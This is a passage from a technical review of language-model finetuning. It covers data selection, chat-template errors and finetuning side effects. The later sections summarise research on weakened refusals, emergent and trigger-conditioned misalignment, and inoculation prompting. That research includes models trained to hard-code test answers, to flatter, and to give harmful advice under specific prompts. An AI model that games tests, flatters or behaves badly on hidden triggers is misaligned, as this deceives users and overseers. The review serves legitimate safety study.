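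*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found that, with pools of a million examples, almost no method in which the model scores its own data clearly beat random selection, and that diversity mattered more than quality. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested selections of 500 to 10,000 examples for particular tasks. Careful selection helped most with the smallest budgets. As the budget grew, random samples often matched or beat popular methods, presumably because a large enough random sample contains plenty of useful examples. On a newer pool, no selection algorithm was consistently best. In some settings, even the strongest methods didn't improve on the model's score without finetuning.

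In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected tenth of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4, outperformed models trained on the full set. But if the extra examples add little, beating the full set is easier than beating a random tenth of it.

### How many examples

For three of their models, Harada and colleagues compared finetuning on 1,000 examples from a dataset with finetuning on 20,000. The larger sets moved the models further from where they started but didn't consistently improve accuracy. More data could even reduce accuracy on factual questions. Ye and colleagues found that Llama 3 models answered these best after finetuning on 240 examples.

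Ivison and colleagues, by contrast, got better results with more data. Going from about 10,000 balanced random examples to 326,000, drawn from the same pool of 5.8 million, raised the average score from 41.1 to 47.5. The score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 29.0 to 43.2, and on grade-school mathematics from 16.5 to 21.8. The two results probably differ because Harada's extra examples came from the same dataset as the first thousand and were mostly similar to them, while Ivison's pool combined many sources with different kinds of task. A developer who wants only a usable format may need very few examples, but one who wants a broad set of skills has reason to keep adding data.

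Harada's team also compared full finetuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Full finetuning did better on mathematical reasoning, and LoRA did slightly better on open-ended questions. However, the LoRA runs used a lower learning rate, and because their batches were larger, they made only about 80 updates over ten passes, compared with more than 300 for full finetuning. Part of the difference may be because the LoRA models trained less.

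### Balancing a mixture

Developers usually combine several datasets and must decide how much of each to include. *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes an early mixture for SmolLM3, a hybrid reasoning model that users can ask either to write out a chain of thought first or to answer directly. The mixture therefore contained data for both modes.

| Dataset | Mode | Examples | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
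|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Conversations | direct | 2,260 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| SystemChats | direct | 33,997 | 35.2% | 28.2% |
| Tülu 3 instruction following | direct | 29,970 | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| Everyday Conversations | reasoning | 2,057 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| SystemChats | reasoning | 27,436 | 28.4% | 38.6% |
| s1k-1.1 | reasoning | 835 | 0.9% | 10.8% |

The last row shows why it matters whether a mixture is measured in examples or tokens. The dataset s1k-1.1 consists of hard problems with long solutions, averaging almost 10,000 tokens per response. Its 835 examples are less than 1% of the 96,555 in the mixture, but they contain 8.2 million of the 76.1 million tokens, or almost 11%. If every token counts equally in the loss, this dataset has about twelve times the influence that its number of examples suggests. Hugging Face therefore advises balancing mixtures by tokens, although this advice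 is not based on an experiment that compared the two ways of counting.

A dataset can be important even if it supplies few of the training tokens. For a model before SmolLM3, the SmolLM team first used WebInstruct, a dataset that looked excellent but was largely science. The finetuned model replied to greetings such as "How are you?" with equations. The team wrote the Everyday Conversations dataset to fix this, and reports that it was crucial for teaching small models to chat. The direct-answer version of Everyday Conversations supplies less than 1% of the tokens in the SmolLM3 mixture, so a model needs some examples of ordinary conversation, but apparently not many.

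The SmolLM3 team trained one model on direct-answer data, one on reasoning data and one on both. On most benchmarks, adding data for one mode made little difference to performance in the other, a separation the team calls a "split brain". The combined data did help on IFEval and a programming benchmark. So a developer can't rely on long worked solutions to improve a hybrid model's direct answers.

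Adding data for a missing skill can also weaken skills the model already has. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with several turns, which are rare in open training data. In their benchmark, a judge compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns with GPT-4's reply to the same question asked on its own. They further trained Olmo 3 7B, after its ordinary SFT, on 10,000 synthetic conversations in which GPT-4.1 wrote related or reworded questions to place before a real user's question.

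The win rate rose from 10.0% to 24.1%. On the same questions without the earlier turns, it rose only from 23.9% to 25.1%, so nearly all the improvement was specific to conversation. But scores fell on IFEval, from 81.3 to 76.7, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 66.7 to 61.4.

The extra turns did not cause these losses. When Graf and colleagues cut a similar set of conversations down to one turn each, IFEval also fell, to 73.0, and MMLU to 59.7. They suspect that SFT makes the model depend heavily on the quality of the models that wrote the data. Another possible cause is that the new conversations came after the original mixture, so the last stretch of training contained only chat. When the team added conversations to the full dataset for preference optimisation, IFEval and MMLU hardly changed. This result fits both explanations, because the training method and the mixture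 both changed.

### Narrower output

A finetuned model often gives better answers than its base model but gives nearly the same answer each time. Average scores can hide this effect of the data, which matters to anyone who samples many attempts at a problem hoping that one is right, and to writers who want several ideas.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) finetuned six models on Alpaca, sampled several responses to each test prompt, and measured the overlap in words and phrases between these responses on a scale from 0 to 100. On short stories, overlap rose from 9–14 to 22–25 in five of the models. The sixth, Qwen3-8B, had already been through other post-training and became slightly more varied. On short instructions, overlap rose in all six, in one case from 12.7 to 44.5. Another language model also rated the finetuned models'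 responses as higher quality, so some of the variety in the base models was probably incoherence.

Researchers attribute the drop in output diversity after finetuning to two causes: the model ignores rare patterns in the finetuning data, and it forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. To test this, they changed the training loss. One version gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly, and another keeps the model from becoming too confident. Each restored some diversity. Combining them brought most models close to the base model's diversity on stories, with slightly lower quality. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because a training loss that keeps a model less certain should make its output more varied whatever caused the drop in diversity.

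Finetuning on data from broader sources appears to restore some of the output diversity lost in earlier SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through its public training stages and sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. After SFT on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, the answers had 62% less diversity of meaning than the base model's. The developers then trained that model on 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources, without the reasoning, and the gap shrank to 38%. The second dataset also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the change.

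The reasoning model's answers were just as alike when Karouzos and colleagues suppressed its chain of thought, so thinking before answering didn't cause the narrowness. On creative writing, the fully trained reasoning model used a more varied vocabulary than the base model but told much more similar stories. Measures of word overlap, like the one Klypa and Cherednichenko used, can therefore miss this kind of loss of variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), which also measures meaning, finds that instruction-tuned models generally tell less varied stories as they get larger.

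Some of the lost diversity is harmless, because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. To exclude this part, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the decline remained, compared with 38% on a set of simple programming tasks. The advantage of the broader SFT data disappeared after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, by which point the model trained on it kept 34% of the base model's diversity and the reasoning model kept 38%.

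## Chat templates and the errors they cause

Two developers who finetune the same base model on the same dataset can still train it on different tokens if their chat templates differ. An error in the template rarely stops training. The loss falls as usual, and the developer notices the error only when using the model, for example because its answers never end. Practitioners have collected many such errors. Most have a clear mechanism, but there are few measurements of how much they harm the model.

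### One conversation in two formats

A template is a small program that developers publish with the model. For each message, it writes a marker for the speaker's role, copies in the text and marks its end. The markers are usually special tokens, vocabulary entries that stand for a boundary and that the tokenizer never splits. The table shows how two common formats, ChatML and the format of Meta's Llama 3, convert the question "What is 2+2?" and the answer "4". OpenAI introduced ChatML, and the Qwen models use it.

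| Part of the sequence | ChatML | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | nothing | start-of-text token |
| Opening of the user's turn | message-start token, "user", newline | header-start token, "user", header-end token, two newlines |
| Question | What is 2+2? | What is 2+2? |
| End of the user's turn | message-end token, newline | end-of-turn token |
| Opening of the assistant's turn | message-start token, "assistant", newline | header-start token, "assistant", header-end token, two newlines |
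| Answer | 4 | 4 |
| End of the assistant's turn | message-end token, newline | end-of-turn token |

If each word or symbol of the content counts as one token, seven tokens of content come with ten tokens of formatting in ChatML and eleven in Llama 3, which has a single token for two newlines. Some formats are simpler. DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses just the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:", according to *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026). Even models with the same base can use different formats. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both finetuned from Mistral 7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct expects each user message between two bracketed markers, while Zephyr expects a role marker before every message.

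At inference, the input ends with the tokens that open the assistant's turn, called the generation prompt. The model has to write the rest, here "4" and the token that closes the turn.

### Why a mismatch matters

Write T for the training template, x for the messages before the response and y for the response. SFT raises

$$\log p(y \mid T(x)),$$

the log-probability of the response after one particular sequence of tokens. If an application uses a different template T′, the model's answer comes from p(y | T′(x)) instead. No training example covered that sequence, so the loss puts no direct constraint on what the model does there.

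The model may still answer well when the formatting changes, because the question is the same. Formatting matters more where the content doesn't determine what comes next. "What is 2+2?" suggests an answer in any format. But after "4", the model could stop, explain the sum or ask another question, so what it does next depends on what it has learned about ending a turn.

### Markers the model doesn't know

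The simplest error is to use a template from another model family. ChatML's markers aren't in Llama 3's vocabulary, so the Llama 3 tokenizer splits each one into several ordinary tokens, such as brackets, bars and letters. A Llama model trained with its own markers then receives a prompt without them, and it may answer in the wrong role or print fragments of a marker in its reply. To check for this error, a developer can tokenize one prompt and confirm that each special marker becomes a single token.

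Adding the missing markers to the vocabulary stops them from being split, but the model hasn't yet learned what they mean. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that copies another model's template, adds its special tokens and enlarges the embedding layer, which holds the numbers that represent each token. Finetuning still has to train the new numbers, which a LoRA run won't do if it leaves the embedding layer fixed. Tokens that were in the vocabulary from the start can also be untrained. PyTorch's finetuning documentation warns that this is true of the extra special tokens in Llama 3's base model, and recommends a plainer format for using that model without finetuning.

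Ordinary text can work as a marker, as it does in DeepSeek-7B-Chat, if training and inference split it into the same tokens. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* describes a case where two programs tokenized a marker differently. In the Llama 2 format, the marker for a user's instruction is a word in square brackets. Hugging Face's software joined all the text before tokenizing it, which gave the opening bracket the number 29961. Axolotl, a finetuning program, tokenized the marker separately and got 518, because the tokenizer has one token for a bracket with a space before it and another for a bracket without. The two sequences look nearly identical as text, so the reliable check is to compare the token numbers.

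The template for Moonshot's model Kimi K3 builds the token sequence directly instead of writing text for the tokenizer to split, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the developers of vLLM, a program for running models.

### Start tokens and generation prompts

Many models expect a start-of-text token at the start of the prompt, and their chat templates add it. If a program renders the conversation as text and then tokenizes it with the default settings, the tokenizer may add a second one. Hugging Face warns that duplicated special tokens hurt performance and suggests rendering and tokenizing in one step. The error appears as two identical token IDs at the start of the prompt.

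How much the start token matters depends on pretraining. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that models pretrained with this token always in first position get drastically worse when it is missing. These models use it as an attention sink, where attention can go when no other token is relevant, and this limits how much information mixes between tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) also found that perplexity was worse without the start token in every Gemma model it tested. But *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found similar benchmark scores for models pretrained with and without a start token, so the harm comes from removing a token the model has learned to rely on.

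These experiments tested a missing start token rather than a doubled one. Doubling the token probably does less damage, because the first position still holds the same token as in training.

A missing generation prompt causes a more obvious failure. The sequence ends with the user's turn, so the model has to open the assistant's turn itself. The usual loss mask excludes the tokens that open that turn, so the model isn't trained to produce them and may continue the user's message instead of replying.

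The opposite error can happen in training, when a program adds a generation prompt after a finished response, so that every example ends with the opening of an empty assistant turn. A developer can catch both errors by printing the end of one training example and of one inference prompt. The training example should end with the closing token, perhaps followed by a newline, and the inference prompt should end with the opening of the assistant's turn. If an application writes the first words of the answer itself, the inference prompt should end with those words instead.

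### A model that doesn't stop

A finetuned model may answer correctly, then write a new user question and answer that too. This happens either because the model hasn't learned to produce the token that ends its turn, or because the program running it is set to stop at a different one. The model's end token appears in the raw output only in the second case.

Many models have more than one end token, so this mistake is easy to make. Llama 3's chat models close a turn with an end-of-turn token, while the base model ends a document with an end-of-text token. A program set up for the base model will therefore keep generating past the end of a chat model's answer. In the online discussion *Why is EOS token added at the end of chat template?* (EOS stands for "end of sequence"), a model's developers explain that they have removed an end token they had added to the template for finetuning. A user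 then asks which of two end tokens to train on. The token used in training has to be one that makes the inference program stop.

The closing token can also be in the training data but be left out of the loss. Training programs process several examples at once and fill up the shorter ones with padding tokens. The loss should ignore the padding, so some programs label every token with the padding token's ID as "ignore". Many base models have no padding token, so developers often pad with an end token instead. If that token also closes the assistant's turn, these programs mask the real closing token along with the padding.

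In the earlier "What is 2+2?" example, masking the end marker would reduce the average loss from 1.84 to 0.69. The training curve would look better, but the model would not be trained on when to stop.

Common advice can cause this fault. Sabr Research's *Fixing EOS Token Errors* includes using the end token as the padding token in its recommended fix for endless conversations. But software that masks padding by token ID would then remove the end token from the loss. Using a separate padding token or masking padding by its position in the sequence avoids the problem.

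A finetuned model may fail to stop even when the intended mask is correct. Clay (2024), in *[Solved] Mistral Cannot Generate eos_token After SFTTrainer Fine-tuning*, describes a Mistral model finetuned with ChatML that didn't produce its end token, although the training was meant to cover the answer and the token that closes it. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, used a helpful safeguard, a test run that prints which tokens the loss will count, in this case the answer and the closing token. This check should look at the final batch, because the training program may not apply the padding mask until it assembles the batch.

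### Whitespace and evaluation

The newlines in a template are tokens, so a missing or extra one slightly changes the sequence the model receives. Spaces can also change the tokens around them. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " blue" and "blue" are different tokens. If a stray space follows the opening of the assistant's turn, the model has to start its answer after a token sequence that was rare in training.

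Whitespace errors matter most in multiple-choice tests that compare answer probabilities, because the test may be scoring the wrong version of a word, with or without a leading space. *Chat Templates*, part of the guide to the widely used benchmarking program lm-evaluation-harness, explains that the program normally puts a space between question and answer but leaves it out when it applies a chat template. Developers can check for whitespace errors by printing the rendered text with every space and newline visible. Strozzi prevented differences between training and inference by using the same formatting functions for both.

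The evaluation program applies the chat template only if the user turns that option on. Otherwise, it tests a chat model on plain text, which few of the model's users will give it. Turning the option on also converts any worked examples in the prompt into earlier turns of a conversation, so the prompts under the two settings can differ in more than the template's markers.

Using the official template doesn't guarantee correct formatting either, because developers revise their templates. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce the published results of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, on calling external tools, and recommends using only versions of the model with an updated template. A conversation with correct markers can also be missing content. Some templates delete earlier reasoning, and SmolLM3 was trained without its system prompts because of an error in preparing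 the data.

### How much a mismatch costs

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews earlier research that found models can be extremely sensitive to the form of a prompt. Sclar and colleagues found performance gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats that had the same meaning but differed in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B Chat. These are extreme cases, and they concern the text of the prompt rather than the role markers. We also can't tell from them how much of the gap would close if the prompt matched the finetuning data.

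Claims about chat templates often come without measurements. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a wrong or missing template causes significant degradation, and Hugging Face's guide says that the wrong control tokens would make performance drastically worse.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to instruction-tuned models from four families, in two sizes each. One such fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Training on the plain sentences with no template strongly degraded the models' ability to follow instructions. When the researchers instead put each sentence inside a user message, left out the assistant's turn and used suitable training settings, the models learned the facts and kept their accuracy on control questions about real entities.

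The appendix gives no figure for the damage, so we can't tell how much of it the template prevented. The team also tried what looks like the proper use of a template, with a question as the user's message, the fact as the assistant's reply, and the loss only on the reply. This didn't give strong results either. So matching the template helped preserve the models' existing behavior, but it didn't ensure that a training format would work.

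*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) measured a milder mismatch. It finetuned Qwen3 models on prompts that contained irrelevant documents, then tested them with and without such documents. Across five model sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy was 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points higher when the test prompts matched the training layout. This effect is small even though adding several documents changes far more of the prompt than a stray newline does, but the documents were inside the prompt and left the boundaries between turns intact.

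Using a model's native chat template can lower its score. *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) tested an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, without further finetuning, using Gemma's own chat template and the Alpaca format, which has plain-text headings for the instruction and the response. On TRACE-8, a set of eight varied tasks, the model averaged 0.31 with the Alpaca format and 0.21 with its own template. The Alpaca format did at least as well on every task.

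On CITB-19, a set of 19 dialogue tasks, average scores were almost equal, at 0.34 with the Alpaca template and 0.35 with the native one. But with the native template, scores on text-generation tasks fell by 0.4 to 0.8, while scores on classification tasks rose by a comparable amount. Many of the tests in both sets compare the model's wording with a reference answer, so some of these differences may reflect style rather than correctness.

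The format used to prompt the untuned model also affects how much finetuning appears to achieve. In one run, the finetuned CaLLM system averaged about 0.35 on TRACE-8, which was 0.04 higher than the untuned model with the Alpaca format and 0.14 higher than the same model with its native template. Celik and colleagues used the stronger Alpaca baseline. Using only the native template would have made the improvement look more than three times as large.

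Two other studies found that models scored higher in mathematics without a template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 questions with and without their native chat templates, keeping the content the same, and the template lowered accuracy in all six. The prompts included a worked example, which already gave the models a format to copy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models improved by about 60% without the template. It suggests that Qwen's developers had included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text. If so, a plain question matched that text better than a templated one. For base models in general, however, the same study found that a template was crucial for answering a question instead of continuing the text.

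### When to match exactly

Matching the template exactly matters most for tokens that control the conversation. If the closing token is wrong, a model can produce the right answer and still be unusable, and a missing generation prompt can make it write the user's messages. The start token is just as important in models that have learned to rely on it. Matching is also a sensible precaution when finetuning a model that already follows instructions, given what happened to Davidson and colleagues' models without a template.

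Safety behavior can depend on formatting too. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed different parts of the template at inference and found that the format substantially changed how much less safe the models were after training, though no single part accounted for the loss. Some developers deliberately format prompts differently in training and inference to preserve safety.

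Models tolerate more variation in the wording and layout of a request, but a stable average score is weak evidence of tolerance. In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples. A phrasing that helped with one question could hurt with another, much as the native template helped on some CITB-19 tasks and hurt on others.

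Developers who expect requests in varied formats can train the model on varied formats. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) finetuned a model on multiple-choice questions alone. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, but its score for robustness across question formats fell slightly, from 0.158 to 0.148. Training on the questions in all the formats raised the robustness score to 0.213. That run used more data, but mixed-format runs with only as much data as the multiple-choice run also scored higher than it on robustness. This supports varying the phrasing of requests in the training data while keeping the same tokens to mark the turns.

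## Side effects outside the training task and the role of the training prompt

A model uses the same weights for every task, so finetuning it on one task can change how it handles others. Training on SuperNI's short answers, for example, made a LLaMA model worse at arithmetic. Training on data that isn't about safety can also make a chat model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, or give harmful advice that nobody asked for. How far these changes spread depends partly on the prompts in the training data, even when the loss mask excludes them.

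### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, finetuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, on ordinary instruction data. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses with the worst rating, before and after one pass through each dataset.

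| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

The starting figures differ slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt, the instructions given to the model at the start of a conversation.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that data that always rewards a helpful answer may push it to favour helpfulness over caution. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, but more passes through the data didn't necessarily do so. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

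Adding refusals to the training data only partly solved the problem. Mixing 250 refusals into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but mixing in 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%.

### Broad harm from insecure code

Finetuning on harmless data makes a model more willing to comply with bad requests. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour started to behave badly in general. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with responses containing security vulnerabilities that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. In conversations unrelated to programming, the finetuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

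The experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, the responses still contained insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control used the same responses as the main experiment, so the difference must have come from the prompts. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for teaching material explains the insecure code without any malicious intent by the assistant.

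In the usual test, a model answers eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times each, and another language model judges the answers. The resulting rates of misaligned answers are hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate for identical outputs changes substantially depending on the judge or the threshold, and that the measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

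The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every field, while training on the correct ones didn't. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones.

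The results were similar for a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so emergent misalignment can't just be the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured. Unlike synthetic bad advice, data that people had written naturally caused broad misalignment only if the finetuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### A bad persona or a nearby prompt

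Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a persona that the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that became more active after training on bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment, and the strongest corresponded to a toxic character. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the finetuned models suppressed their misalignment. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, at least in GPT-4o.

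As an alternative to the persona explanation, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the harm spreads to prompts that the model represents much like the training data. They finetuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each of 822 test prompts, they used the model before finetuning to measure the distance between the prompt's representation and that of the average training prompt. The finetuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm, compared with −0.07 for the models before finetuning.

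The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and picked the layer of the network that worked best. Open-ended prompts were also closer to the advice datasets, and they leave more room for a harmful answer. But the insecure-code models showed the same pattern without that confound. The team also changed the format directly, rewriting medical advice and statements of taste as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity on a question before finetuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

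The two explanations are partly compatible, since closeness to the training data could determine where a bad persona appears. But Li and colleagues' results count against one shared persona behind every case. In one Olmo model, the internal direction associated with misalignment after training on medical advice was similar to the one after training on financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical), but unrelated to the one after training on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Researchers still dispute the cause, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also lists explanations based on the training process.

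Researchers also disagree about how easily the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues used about 200 benign examples to remove misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in response length between the harmful and harmless data. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that none of the training-time defences tested so far, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model, fully preserves the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one.

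### Misalignment that needs a trigger

A model can pass the usual misalignment test and still behave badly when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, the models gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the usual questions, respectively. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time.

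The trigger for misaligned answers can be a topic instead of a format. GPT-4o finetuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Later training on good data reduced the problem much more. After GPT-4o was finetuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

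These results also change the interpretation of Betley's teaching control. GPT-4.1 models trained on it were almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but when the question came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. So in GPT-4.1, the harmless reason in the training prompt confined the misbehaviour to similar prompts instead of removing it.

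### A safety prompt only at test time

Developers can use this dependence on the prompt to protect a model. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave the first controlled demonstration in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They finetuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the GSM8K mathematics problems and varied the training and test prompts independently. The minimal prompt contained only the question and Llama's instruction markers. The safety prompt added Meta's recommended system prompt, an instruction to be helpful but safe.

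They measured safety on 400 direct harmful requests from categories in which finetuned models often fail. The attack success rate is the share of these requests whose responses GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating. The results are percentages, averaged over three runs for the finetuned models.

| Training prompt | Test prompt | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| no finetuning | minimal | 20.3 | 2.75 |
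| no finetuning | safety | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| minimal | minimal | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| minimal | safety | 30.0 | 1.1 |
| safety | minimal | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| safety | safety | 33.5 | 18.1 |

The safest finetuned model was trained without the safety prompt and tested with it, a strategy that Lyu and colleagues call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". This strategy lowered accuracy by about three points. Using the safety prompt in both training and testing produced the least safe model in the table, probably because the prompt always came before a plain answer to a mathematics question during finetuning and never before a refusal, so the model stopped associating it with refusing.

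The mismatch between training and test templates seems to help even apart from the meaning of the safety prompt. Lyu and colleagues trained models with five templates. For each of the three test templates that used Llama's instruction markers, the model trained with the same template had the highest attack success rate of the five.

How much damage finetuning does depends on which requests are tested. On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the model finetuned and tested with the minimal prompt had an attack success rate of only 0.26%, compared with 0.19% before finetuning.

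Adding the safety prompt only at test time also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack success rate was 4.5%, compared with 27% when the prompt was also in the training data, and accuracy was almost the same (72.4% versus 73.1%). The finetuned model was still less safe than the untuned model, which answered only 0.75% of the harmful requests when given the safety prompt. In both models, stopping training early gave a worse balance of accuracy and safety than this strategy. Models trained with one safety prompt and tested with another still became noticeably less safe.

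Lyu and colleagues also added 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses to the mathematics data. Attack success on direct requests fell almost to zero, whichever templates were used. But the added examples gave much less protection against requests that looked different from them. On 100 prompts that began like a mathematics problem and ended with a harmful request, the model trained and tested with the minimal prompt had an attack success rate of 14%, compared with 22% without the added examples. Using the safety prompt at test time lowered the rate to 4%.

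### Asking for the unwanted behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting goes further by changing the training prompt to ask for the behaviour the developer doesn't want. The developer removes the request when using the model. Two teams developed the method at about the same time and published it under the same name.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model almost never used Spanish without that prompt, but still often wrote in capitals. When the prompt instead contained an instruction to capitalise, the model learned to use Spanish but not capitals.

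The team then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure-code examples. This nearly eliminated emergent misalignment on the usual questions, though the model still wrote insecure code. Training on a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes emergent misalignment, although nothing in the dataset is harmful. The same prompt reduced emergent misalignment in that case too.

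The meaning of the training prompt matters. A prompt describing a model whose code often has subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment caused by finetuning on insecure code. A similar description that didn't mention the errors had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on four other problems. In one, they trained Qwen2 7B on programs that passed the test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than the original model, even though every training example hard-coded the answer. The method also reduced flattery in mathematics answers, toxicity in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use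 the programming language C#, did much worse. In most comparisons, inoculation also worked better than adding a safety instruction only at test time.

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing a prompt by first checking which ones make the original model show the unwanted behaviour. In four cases, how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour correlated with how well the prompt later worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen2 base model followed none of the instructions to cheat, so the check was no help in distinguishing good prompts from bad ones.

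Safety training can create the same difficulty. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts meant to elicit harmful advice often failed to do so in the original model, perhaps because it refused. Small changes in wording also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" was much less effective.

### Where inoculation fails

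Other prompts can often still elicit the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in a model inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

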